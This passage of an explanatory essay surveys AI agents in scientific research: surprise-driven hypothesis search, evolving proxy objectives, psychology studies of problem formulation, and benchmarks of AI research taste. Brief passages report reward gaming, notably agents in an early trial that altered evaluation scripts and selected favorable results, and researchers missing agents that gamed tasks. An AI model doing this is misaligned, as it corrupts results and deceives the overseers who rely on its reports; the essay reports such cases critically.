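Later systems change how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. This addresses the stepping-stone problem, since a poor agent can earn a high value if its descendants do well. But the system can only estimate that value after producing and testing some descendants, which takes a lot of compute. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit its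 own self-modification procedure.

### Searching for surprise

AutoDiscovery, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), goes further by starting without a research question. It receives a dataset, proposes hypotheses about it, writes code to test them, and uses the results to decide where to look next. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, reward it for *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how far evidence moves an observer's beliefs. Here the observer is a language model, and the formula is

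$$\text{surprise} = D_{KL}\big(P(\theta \mid \text{results}) \,\|\, P(\theta)\big)$$

where θ is the probability that the hypothesis is true of the data, and the KL divergence compares the model's beliefs about θ after and before it sees the results. The program estimates these beliefs by asking the model the same question many times. For example:

- **Before the analysis,** the model answers "true" 2 times out of 10, which gives an estimate of 25%.
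- **After the analysis,** it answers "true" 9 times out of 10, which raises the combined estimate to 55%.

The surprise is about 2.4 nats. In practice, the search uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if the estimate crosses 50%, as it does here, and 0 otherwise. AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree and tends to extend branches that have produced many surprises or that it has rarely visited.

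With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search strategies. All the strategies searched for surprise, so this result shows that the tree search is efficient but doesn't show that surprise is a good objective. In a better test, people with graduate degrees in science or engineering rated hypotheses from searches with different rewards. They found 67% of the hypotheses from the Bayesian search surprising, compared with 11% to 21% when the reward was the model's own judgment of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

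But the raters did not find the Bayesian hypotheses any more interesting or useful. Average ratings on both questions were between 0.73 and 0.80 for every reward used in the search. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues suggest that people have no clear shared idea of what "interesting" means. Another possible explanation is that surprise has little to do with a finding's value.

The reward has another weakness, which *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) tries to fix. AutoDiscovery measures the model's initial belief without accounting for what the search has already found. If it unexpectedly finds that longer fish live in shallower lakes, it can earn another reward for finding that heavier fish do too, even though the first result makes the second likely. The paper proposes showing the model earlier findings before measuring its belief. This increased the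 total surprise across five fields, when surprise was measured against these informed beliefs, but the increase doesn't show that the findings were more valuable.

### A lead on lobular breast cancer

In *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, Majumder, Linak and colleagues tried AutoDiscovery on a heavily studied dataset of 1,097 breast cancer patients. In the first run, it tested 100 hypotheses with no expert guidance. The model rated 27 of them more likely to be true after the analysis, but the researchers judged none clinically useful.

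An oncologist then spent about four hours writing short comments on 26 of those hypotheses. AutoDiscovery used the comments to guide its tests of 500 more. The hypothesis with the third-largest upward shift in belief was that lobular tumors, a less common type, show more activity in two immune-related genes than ductal tumors do. Immunotherapy trials have often excluded patients with lobular tumors because doctors thought these tumors triggered little immune response.

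The finding held up in a second group of patients, though the differences were small (a median of 5.54 versus 5.48 for one gene, and 5.51 versus 5.45 for the other). The researchers also found more of the relevant immune cells in 12 lobular tumors than in normal breast tissue, but this doesn't test the original claim, which compared lobular tumors with ductal ones. Earlier studies had already suggested a stronger immune response in lobular cancer, so the result may have surprised the model more than it would a specialist.

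The comments probably helped, but the guided run was also five times as long, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the oncologist. In Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), the developers likewise report that hypotheses could look statistically surprising but make little biological or clinical sense without an expert's input. Generating hypotheses is no longer the difficult part, since users had generated more than 46,000 by May 2026, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026).

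### Rewriting the measure during the search

Another approach keeps the research goal fixed and lets agents revise the measure of progress. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) used it to design programs for 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a solver must make a long list of conditions true at once. The goal was to solve large problems efficiently. Testing every design on large problems takes too much computation, so the search needs a proxy for performance on them. A poor proxy will favor the wrong designs, and speed on small problems can be a poor proxy because a design that is fast on them may slow down badly as the problems grow.

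One agent repeatedly wrote new proxies, which eventually numbered 42. The system ranked all the designs by each proxy and combined the rankings, giving each proxy a weight proportional to

$$\max(\tilde{\tau}, 0) \times 0.9^{\,\text{age}}$$

Here τ̃ is the proxy's median rank correlation with the other proxies, and age is counted in rounds. A proxy whose rankings mostly conflict with the others gets no weight, and a proxy loses about 65% of its weight after ten rounds. A supervising agent could also raise or lower the weights. Over time, the proxies shifted from extrapolating small results to rewarding success on large problems.

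On problems with 2,560 variables, the leading design needed a median of about 655,000 steps, while the baseline had solved fewer than half of them after 25 million. This is a more than 38-fold improvement, but the baseline was an existing solver of the same type with tuned settings, so the figure doesn't measure how much revising the proxies contributed.

The researchers ran the same search with different objectives and recorded the largest problem size each could solve more than half the time. All of them started at 453 variables.

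| Objective | Largest size solved |
|---|---|
| Evolving proxies | 1,280 |
| Evolving proxies, no supervising agent | 905 |
| One fixed proxy supplied by an expert, first run | 2,560 |
| The same fixed proxy, second run | 640 |

The fixed proxy produced both the best and the worst result in this table. Its first run also found the fastest solver in the study, which needed about 68,000 steps on problems with 1,810 variables, compared with 125,000 for the leading design from the evolving proxies. Other fixed proxies, which the researchers chose to expose particular weaknesses, reached between 453 and 905, although those runs were shorter. One or two runs per setting are too few to determine which approach is better on average.

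It does show how the evolving proxies can prevent a mistake. The expert's proxy ranked one design second out of 414 because its results fitted a smooth curve, although nobody had tested it beyond 320 variables. The combined ranking put it 172nd. But agreement among the proxies doesn't guarantee quality, because if most of them share a flaw, their agreement gives the flaw more weight. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra acknowledge this risk, which is greater because a single language model wrote the proxies.

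### Objections to the stepping-stone argument

Novelty and surprise are measures too, so Goodhart's law applies to them. Researchers in reinforcement learning often illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded for seeing things it can't predict and ends up watching static on a television. The robots outside the maze had the same problem. Lehman and Stanley reply that novelty search doesn't solve every problem and works best when the problem limits what a candidate can do. They also note that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better in the open maze. But much research resembles the open maze, with many possibilities to search. A patient dataset with 50 variables has 1,225 pairs to compare, even before anyone divides the patients by age or treatment.

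A language model narrows the search because it has learned which ideas people consider sensible. The networks in the maze lacked this advantage, which can also help with a fixed goal, since an agent that has learned about finger traps won't just keep pulling. A fixed objective may therefore mislead today's agents less easily than the 2011 results suggest. But AutoDiscovery used a language model and still produced 100 hypotheses of no clinical use.

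Many discoveries also came from fixed targets, including AlphaEvolve's mathematical constructions. Stanley and Lehman's argument concerns ambitious goals, so they could answer that the stepping stones to these results were already in place. That answer is hard to test if people can judge a goal's ambition only after someone has reached it. Lehman and Stanley's definition of deception has a similar weakness. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the objective in a reasonable time, so pursuing the objective fails on deceptive problems by definition. We still don't know how many research problems are deceptive, and we can't find out from mazes designed to be deceptive.

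The history of music cannot either, because people remember the unplanned developments that led to rock and roll and have forgotten most of those that led nowhere.

The argument against fixed objectives applies most strongly to scoring every step by its closeness to the goal, and much less to defining success in advance. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem specified what a solution had to prove, but it did not score partial progress and left mathematicians free to try any approach. Similarly, the agents in the April 2026 weak-to-strong experiment shared one score but made more progress when each started in a different direction.

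### Choosing an approach

A fixed objective suits a question when the evaluator is sound and small gains tend to lead to larger ones, as when an agent tunes a training method. Researchers can check the second condition with a few short runs from different starting points. If the runs all stall at similar scores with similar solutions, the measure may be deceptive, or the runs may have reached a real limit.

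If the score is trustworthy but the search stalls, an archive or a MAP-Elites grid is a sensible next step, because it keeps the success criterion and changes only which results the agent builds on. It takes more computing time because the agent spends some runs on candidates that look worse. Revising the proxy makes more sense when researchers can test the real goal only occasionally, but they then need to keep that test out of the agents' control. In early trials with fewer restrictions, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra's agents altered evaluation scripts and selected favorable results.

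Searching for novelty or surprise suits a question that nobody can yet state precisely, provided that experiments are cheap and an expert can recognize a valuable result. The expert's time is likely to be the main limit. In the breast cancer study, each hypothesis cost about 20 cents to test and took ten minutes to review, so 500 hypotheses would cost about $100 to test and take an oncologist 83 hours to review. The researchers followed up only the 13 hypotheses with the largest upward shifts in belief, because many of those the analysis supported merely reflected known biology. A promising result can then become a fixed objective. For example, the claim about lobular tumors was specific enough to test on other patients, with a measure and a comparison chosen beforehand.

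## Problem formulation as a human skill

The oncologist in the breast cancer study supplied what Bodhisattwa Majumder, one of AutoDiscovery's developers, calls scientific taste. Ai2 describes this as the judgment needed to tell an interesting result from one that is trivial, implausible, already understood or unlikely to lead anywhere. Researchers presumably need similar judgment to turn a vague question into an objective. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied what such judgment consists of, often by giving experts and beginners the same task.

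### Art students in search of a problem

The psychologists Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. In a presented problem, such as a textbook exercise, the question, the method and the form of a good answer are clear from the start. In a discovered problem, the person has to work out all three. Most problems fall somewhere in between. An agent with a well-posed objective has a largely presented problem, because someone else has already worked out the question and the form of a good answer, though the agent may still have to find the method.

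In *The Systems Model of Creativity*, Csikszentmihalyi (2014) reprints his co-authored 1971 study of 31 male students at a leading art school. The students came one at a time to a studio with 27 objects on a table, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book and a gearshift. Each student arranged some of the objects on a second table and made a drawing. Before the student began to draw, an observer recorded how many objects he handled, how unusual his choices were and how much he explored them, for example by looking through a prism or folding a hat into new shapes.

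Five artists and critics then rated the drawings without knowing who had made them. Students who explored more produced drawings that the judges considered more original, but not better crafted. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, gives the correlation between exploration and originality as 0.54. With 31 students, the 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.75, so the link could be fairly weak or very strong. The contrast with craftsmanship is less certain, because the judges' ratings of originality and craftsmanship correlated at 0.76.

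Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students. Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art altogether. Sawyer calls the findings decisive but doesn't say how many of the others had left, so these counts don't show how strongly exploring was linked to staying in art. Freeman (1994), in the *Appendix* to a later book on the same artists, agrees that the explorers seemed to gain the most recognition early on. But sociable people and those who could withstand the pressures of the art world also did better.

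Scoring well on creativity tests was clearly not enough for a career in art. The women in the wider project outscored the men on these tests and got better ratings from their teachers, but eighteen years later none of them was known professionally as an artist, while at least six of the men were becoming established.

Later research found a weaker link between finding problems and creativity. Abdulla combined 40 studies of 6,649 people and found an average correlation of 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. The results varied greatly between studies. One study that used a method similar to that of the 1971 study found a negative relationship between formulating a problem and solving it. Many of the studies measured creativity with short tests, such as listing square objects, which have little to do with research.

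Rostan's 1994 study, which compared 80 male artists and scientists, comes closest to studying research of those in Abdulla's review. Those with critical acclaim spent a larger share of their time finding the problem than those who were merely competent. This fits the pattern among the art students, but it doesn't show that a scientist who spent longer on formulation would do better work, since able people may simply see more possibilities to explore.

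### What kind of problem is it?

Experts also seem to notice different things in a problem than novices do. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics, and neither group could use pencil and paper while sorting.

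The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike. All eight paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. The doctoral students instead grouped problems by the law of physics needed to solve them. Six of the eight paired two problems that looked quite different but both depended on the conservation of energy. The two groups made almost the same number of categories, but the doctoral students took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30.

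In a second experiment, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 physics problems in which the appearance and the relevant law varied independently. Two problems differed only in their final question, which changed the law that applied. One undergraduate sorted all 20 by appearance and labeled two momentum problems "Conservation of Energy" because their wording mentioned energy. A physics professor disagreed with the researchers' classification of one problem, and a graduate student disagreed on four.

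Wolf's *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012) notes that the 1981 study led to many others in physics and elsewhere. One of them, Mason and Singh's *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, used some of the original problems and reports contrasting findings. Their *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* tested three classes of more than a hundred students each and treats sorting as only one of several proxies for expertise. The eight undergraduates in the 1981 study were probably too few to represent beginners in general.

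Sorting problems is also very different from formulating them, because every problem on the cards already had a question and a known answer, which a researcher with a vague goal lacks. But a similar skill may help in choosing a measure. Someone who sorts tests by appearance might treat a stated opinion and a bare challenge as the same kind of pushback, despite Huang and Zhang's evidence that they differ.

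### Soviet farms and cola

In 1983, James Voss and two colleagues published the classic study of problems with no agreed answer, which Schunn and Anderson describe in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*. The participants were political scientists who specialized in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialized in other regions, chemists, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. They had to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity and explain how they would increase production.

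Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists backed their solutions with long chains of argument.

The chemists were experienced scientists, yet they performed no differently from the undergraduates. This suggests that skill at formulating problems in one field doesn't automatically carry over to another. Schunn and Anderson propose that the chemists may instead have had the skill but not known enough about the subject to use it.

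A 1993 study by Schraagen separated these two kinds of knowledge more clearly. Participants designed a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a store brand. Psychologists who specialized in the senses and those from other areas both worked systematically, first understanding the problem, then choosing a type of experiment and refining it. Graduate students and undergraduates were less systematic. But other specialists judged the specialists' designs to be much better. The other psychologists' designs were logical, but many would probably have failed for practical reasons.

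The same division probably applies to objectives for agents. A careful researcher from another field could write an objective with a measure, a baseline and a stopping rule, and still miss a problem that anyone who had run such experiments would expect, such as a judge model that gives longer answers higher scores.

Both tasks had practical goals, and neither let participants see a result and try again, as scientists normally do to improve a question. Schunn and Anderson therefore had participants design experiments on a computer that returned simulated results. They compared four memory researchers, six psychologists from other areas and 30 undergraduates, and concluded that psychologists share many general skills that bright undergraduates lack. However, the participants were given two theories to choose between, so someone had already formulated the question.

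### Advice from scientists

Some scientists have written advice on choosing problems, based on their own careers rather than controlled comparisons. A successful scientist can't know how a different choice would have turned out.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask colleagues what the important problems in their field were, and then why they weren't working on them. In a 1986 talk, he said that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it, which rules out time travel, however valuable it would be.

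In 2009, the biologist Uri Alon suggested comparing problems by how feasible they are and how much knowledge they would add. A new student might start with an easy problem, while a more experienced researcher can take on a harder one. In Alon's laboratory, newcomers don't commit to a problem in their first three months. Alon also tells students to expect to get lost on the way to the planned result, and to watch for a better problem while they are lost.

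The bioengineer Michael Fischbach observed in 2024 that researchers often spend days choosing a problem and years solving it. Fischbach recommends estimating a project's impact and chance of success at the start, and fixing one part at a time. For instance, a researcher might settle on a disease but leave the technique open. Fischbach also treats a project as a decision tree, so a failed experiment is a point at which to choose another branch.

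The advice and the psychological studies agree on one point, that researchers should spend longer on the problem before trying to solve it. Their agreement is weak support for it, since successful scientists and the experts in those studies learned their habits in much the same places.

### Briefing an agent

Published projects give only a rough idea of how much time people spend on an agent's objective. People usually spent a few hours at most on the objective for an AlphaEvolve problem, but it took up most of Carlini's own work on the C compiler. These accounts come from skilled people whose projects largely succeeded, so other researchers may spend much less time.

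The mistakes people make are better documented than the time they spend. Examples include the shortcuts that the weak-to-strong team failed to foresee and Amazon's clustering score. Herdagdelen and colleagues' analysts were also ready to accept whichever measure the agent favored. But none of this work compared trained with untrained people, so it doesn't show whether training would prevent such mistakes.

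Another difficulty is noticing when an agent games its task. Some AI safety researchers say they have missed this even when supervising only a handful of agents. These are personal accounts, with no count of how often it happened, but they are believable given how much an agent can write in a day.

Revisions to an objective may also matter more than its first version. At an Ai2 event in August 2026, Majumder argued that current agents are hard to steer through long investigations, in which new results and papers keep changing what a scientist wants. If that is right, scientists will need to keep revising an agent's objective as the work proceeds, much as they do when supervising a student.

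### Does the skill become more valuable?

Wen and colleagues' claim that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving toward designing evaluations is a version of a simple economic argument. Suppose a project takes two weeks to formulate and twenty to carry out. Formulation is 9% of the time, and doing it twice as fast shortens the project by 5%. If agents cut the twenty weeks to one, formulation is 67% of the time, and doing it twice as fast shortens the project by a third.

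This arithmetic is sound, but the statement about alignment research is a judgment based largely on one project. The project's results don't show how scarce good evaluation designers are, or how much better an expert's evaluation would have been than a beginner's.

Csikszentmihalyi had a similar argument with Herbert Simon decades earlier. Simon reported that a computer program, given the right information, could repeat in minutes discoveries that had taken scientists years, such as the elliptical orbits of the planets. He concluded that creativity was just fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that the original scientists had to decide which information mattered, while Simon had given the program both the information and the method. This reply leaves open whether a machine could learn to make such decisions too.

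Stephen Salerno, a public health researcher who spoke at the Ai2 event, called AI an amplifier rather than an equalizer, because it makes good study design more powerful and spreads the effects of bad design further. This is his opinion, but it fits what happened with the flawed objectives described earlier.

A bad formulation wastes less time when experiments are quick. Waiting three months to choose a problem makes sense if a poor choice wastes years. If an agent can test an idea overnight, a researcher may learn more by trying five versions of a question than by thinking about one for a month. This works only if the researcher can tell which of the five results is worth having, so some of the judgment shifts from before the experiment to after it.

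Some valuable requests also need very little formulation. One researcher used an AI system to test algorithms from their own published papers, and it flagged an error in one of them. Checking the answer was harder than stating the request. After investigating, the researcher agreed and asked the journal to retract the paper.

Many people can reuse one good evaluation. If a benchmark takes 400 hours to build and 100 teams use it, each team's share is four hours. Hundreds of groups have used public benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues' agents worked mainly with existing ones. Reuse could concentrate demand for this skill among a few specialists. But it also spreads the specialists' mistakes, as it did with SWE-bench Verified. A public benchmark also becomes less useful as models learn its answers, so someone has to build a replacement.

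People might also lose the skill if they stop running experiments. Schraagen's results give some indirect support for this worry. The specialists did better largely because they knew what would work in practice, and they had presumably learned much of that from their own experiments. A student who only writes objectives and reads summaries may never learn it. Reading an agent's logs and failed runs might teach the same things, but we can't tell from the studies of experts, because everyone in them had learned to do research before agents could do it.

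## Whether AI systems can formulate research problems

Losing the skill would matter less if AI systems could formulate problems themselves. But formulation involves several tasks, and a system may do one well and another badly. The table lists the tasks separately, using the chat company's question about whether its assistant gives in too easily as an example.

| Task | For the company | What researchers compare AI systems with |
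|---|---|---|
| Finding a method for a fixed objective | Train the assistant to lose fewer right answers | Scores that people reached on the same objective |
| Choosing experiments | Decide which training run to try next and what its result means | Experts with the same computing budget |
| Choosing a measure for a given question | Decide what counts as giving in | Criteria that people wrote |
| Posing the question | Suspect that pushback causes a problem at all | Ideas and papers from human researchers |
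| Judging whether a question is worth asking | Decide whether to study this before hallucination | Experts' preferences, and how the research turned out |

The experiments on weak-to-strong training and alignment failures showed that agents are good at finding methods, but in both, people had already chosen the question and the measure.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the choice of experiments from the programming. The model being tested described each experiment in words. A second agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. It was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor over five days. The eight tasks included selecting training data and protecting models against adversarial prompts.

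Twenty-four experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task set the standard. The main result is a ratio:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needed to reach it}}$$

The multiplier is 2 if the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its runs cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run.

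This standard is demanding because it compares a model's average over six runs with the best of several people. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. The figures for the newest models are partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare those models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result into expert units.

The multiplier applies only to these tasks, this budget and this programming agent. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the separate agent, so separating the jobs doesn't seem to hold models back. That comparison doesn't cover the experts, who may lose more by having to describe every experiment to the agent if they normally write and read their own code.

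The transcripts also show a weakness in how models interpret results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Neither group was especially inventive. An AI classifier checked for components with no precedent in the literature and found none in 540 of the models' final submissions, or in any of the experts'.

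### Choosing a measure

TasteVal normally gives the model a score after each submission. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, so the model had to find its own way to measure progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the score.

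Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often searched for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted its scores on the hidden test poorly. So Opus 5.0 seems to have chosen better measures, although both models lost a similar share of their efficiency.

When no program can compute a score, researchers often use a *rubric*, a list of weighted pass-or-fail criteria. A judge model checks each criterion, and the score is the weighted share that a response meets. *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates rubrics automatically from a published paper and its code. The system starts from the goal of reproducing the paper and splits it into smaller and smaller checks. It then improved on the published results of 105 papers,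 taking about five hours for each. But it relied mainly on the checks that compared its numbers with the paper's, and the original researchers had already chosen what to measure. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a model can choose a measure itself.

Direct comparisons with human-written rubrics are less favorable. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) ranked eight models' answers to professional, consumer and medical tasks, once with an AI-written rubric and once with an expert's. Rankings from the best automatic method had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with those from the experts' rubrics. Two experts' rubrics wouldn't agree perfectly either, so a correlation of 1 isn't a realistic target. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models without special training write rubrics that share little wording with human ones and agree only moderately in meaning, including on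 research tasks.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a poor rubric matters. Judge models picked the response they thought people had preferred from each of 1,147 pairs. Seven models were right 47% to 60% of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% of the time with human-written rubrics. Guessing would give 50%. So the models were far better at applying good criteria than at writing them. The researchers chose misleading pairs, such as those where the worse response was much longer, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. The models are also no longer the newest.

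More computing did not close the gap between model-written and human rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 57% however many rubrics it wrote for each request, but 75% with only two criteria from a human rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues' method, which tests draft criteria on sample responses, reached 60% on the same benchmark, though they counted only pairs with clearly different scores.

An imperfect rubric can still be useful. When Tkachenko and colleagues trained a small model on medical rubrics their system had written, the model's score on physicians' rubrics rose by 20.5%. They still recommend that experts always review the system's rubrics.

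### Noticing a badly posed question

One request in RubricBench reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It doesn't give an interest rate or make clear whether the 120,000 is a single deposit. If it is, it grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 519,000 at 5%. The human-written rubric rewards a response that asks for the missing rate. The AI-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards a response that assumes 3% and penalizes the one that asks.

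Another request is for code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric requires the response to say that this is unrealistic and state which queries it covers. The AI-written rubric requires particular programming tools and complete coverage, so it favors a response that falsely claims to handle every query. The researchers chose these two everyday requests as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often models make this mistake or whether they make it with research questions.

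Models seem to find faults more reliably when asked to look for them. Coding agents tend to guess at missing requirements, but GPT-5.2 found most of the errors in formal mathematical statements when asked to check for them. It also raised many false alarms. A researcher could therefore ask the agent to search for missing information as a separate task, before it starts on the answer.

### Posing the question

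Early results on AI-generated research ideas were encouraging. In a 2024 study with more than 100 language processing researchers, reviewers rated ideas from an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than those of human experts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

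In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from that study and write a short paper about it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each. Other researchers reviewed the papers without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or an AI system.

| Average overall score, from 1 to 10 | Idea on paper | After the experiments |
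|---|---|---|
| Experts' ideas | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference was not statistically significant. The tournament that selected the AI ideas may have contributed to the fall, because choosing a few winners from thousands of candidates by how good they look favors ideas with hidden flaws.

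Studies from 2026 still find a gap between the research agents propose and the research people publish. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers people published in 2026. An AI judge checked whether a proposal and a paper had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rare matches counted for more. On this measure, the proposals covered the content of the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers covered one another's.

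The proposals matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. So the agents could find the topics people were working on but had more trouble turning a topic into something specific enough to carry out.

Matching other people's papers is a questionable sign of quality, since researchers follow fashions and a very original idea may match nothing. Zhong and colleagues therefore also asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the AI proposals lower, especially on their chances of success, and rated those that resembled no human paper lowest, which partly supports using matches as a measure of quality. But the human researchers knew about developments in 2026 that the agents could not look up, and several of the six models were lightweight, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 18% figure probably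 understates what the best models can do.

AI ideas also seem less varied. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers, found a few earlier works behind each one, and asked nine models for a new idea based on those works. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Some of this difference may come from the task, because the models received four to eight papers together and were told to look for gaps across them, which is a strong hint to combine them.

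### Judging what is worth asking

People find this difficult too. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers' scores for an idea on paper were mostly weakly correlated with its scores after the experiments.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 68% for ratings given with strong confidence. From these ratings, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals with large differences in score, and estimate that researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

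Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. The test measures how often the models agree with researchers, so it doesn't show which proposals would have led to better research.

In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written ideas. The best of 14 AI judges agreed with the scientists' overall preferences 72.6% of the time. The judges were especially weak at assessing feasibility, and missed methodological weaknesses in ideas that sounded plausible. *HindSight* (2026), which compares ideas with later high-impact papers, likewise finds that AI judges overrate ideas that sound novel. Using an AI judge to filter AI ideas is therefore risky, because it may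 pass many that would fail in practice.

Models may find narrower judgments easier to learn. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), specially trained small models beat frontier models at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Such predictions could help an agent avoid many wasted runs. But the models are given the research goal and benchmark, so they don't judge whether the goal is worth pursuing.

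### Does an automated researcher need taste?

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Researchers disagree about how much judgment such a system would need.

Wen and colleagues doubt that formulating research problems requires research taste beyond a diverse set of directions to explore. Their weak-to-strong agents made much more progress when each started in a different direction, and in the August 2026 study of alignment failures, starting from human experts' ideas gave agents no lasting advantage. The case for this view depends on how much money and time each test takes. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an agent's. If a test costs $20, the agent spends about $1,000 per success and the researcher about $100, and a laboratory might pay the difference to keep the work going overnight.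 If each test takes three months and tests must run one at a time, the agent needs more than twelve years per success.

Even tests that are easy to run help only if the evaluator can recognize a success. Diversity gives agents more ways to meet an objective, but also more ways to exploit any flaw in it. Wen and colleagues' evidence comes from a problem where people had supplied the score, so it supports their view much more strongly for finding methods than for choosing questions.

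TasteVal found that the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Optimists could also take this as a sign that skill at choosing questions might improve in the same way. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that other parts of research taste may improve more slowly. Even on their own tasks, final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, so models have gained more in speed than in the quality of their final results.

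*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the obstacle is how developers train and deploy these systems, not a lack of scale or tools. Experiments in natural science are slow, give only partial answers and need interpretation, so agents lack the quick feedback available in mathematics. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from mathematics to biology. But the argument applies to current training methods, and a different kind of system might overcome the obstacle.

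A more lasting objection is that formulating a research problem requires value judgments. According to *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025), Battleday and Gershman describe formulating a scientific problem as choosing which phenomena to explain and what a theory of them must satisfy, and they say these choices involve taste as well as facts. Many choices also depend on what is at stake. For example, whether a company should accept a more stubborn assistant in return for fewer lost answers depends on who uses it and how a mistake would harm them. An AI system might predict those harms accurately, but someone would still have to decide whose losses matter most and take responsibility for the decision.

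However, people can delegate a decision without giving up their values. A funding agency sets priorities and lets others pick the projects. An agent could work the same way and ask when a priority is unclear. This approach seems to suit most research questions, which depend largely on what is already known and what is feasible. It works less well when nobody has stated the priorities, because the agent may fill them in unnoticed, much as it did for Herdagdelen and colleagues' analysts.

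Pereira, Mendez and Baldassarre (2025), in *Towards AI Agents Supported Research Problem Formulation*, propose that an agent draft the problem, the evidence and the research questions, and that researchers and practitioners then revise the draft together and decide whether to go ahead. The paper illustrates this with an imagined scenario, so it is not yet known whether the process produces better questions.

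### Who checks an objective that an AI wrote?

If an AI system writes an objective, someone must check it against the purpose. A second AI system could do this, but it might also misunderstand the purpose. A third could check the second, and so on. The same chain of checks can arise when people write the objectives. In practice, the chain ends when someone who knows what they wanted looks at the results, or when the results have consequences outside the test, such as customer complaints.

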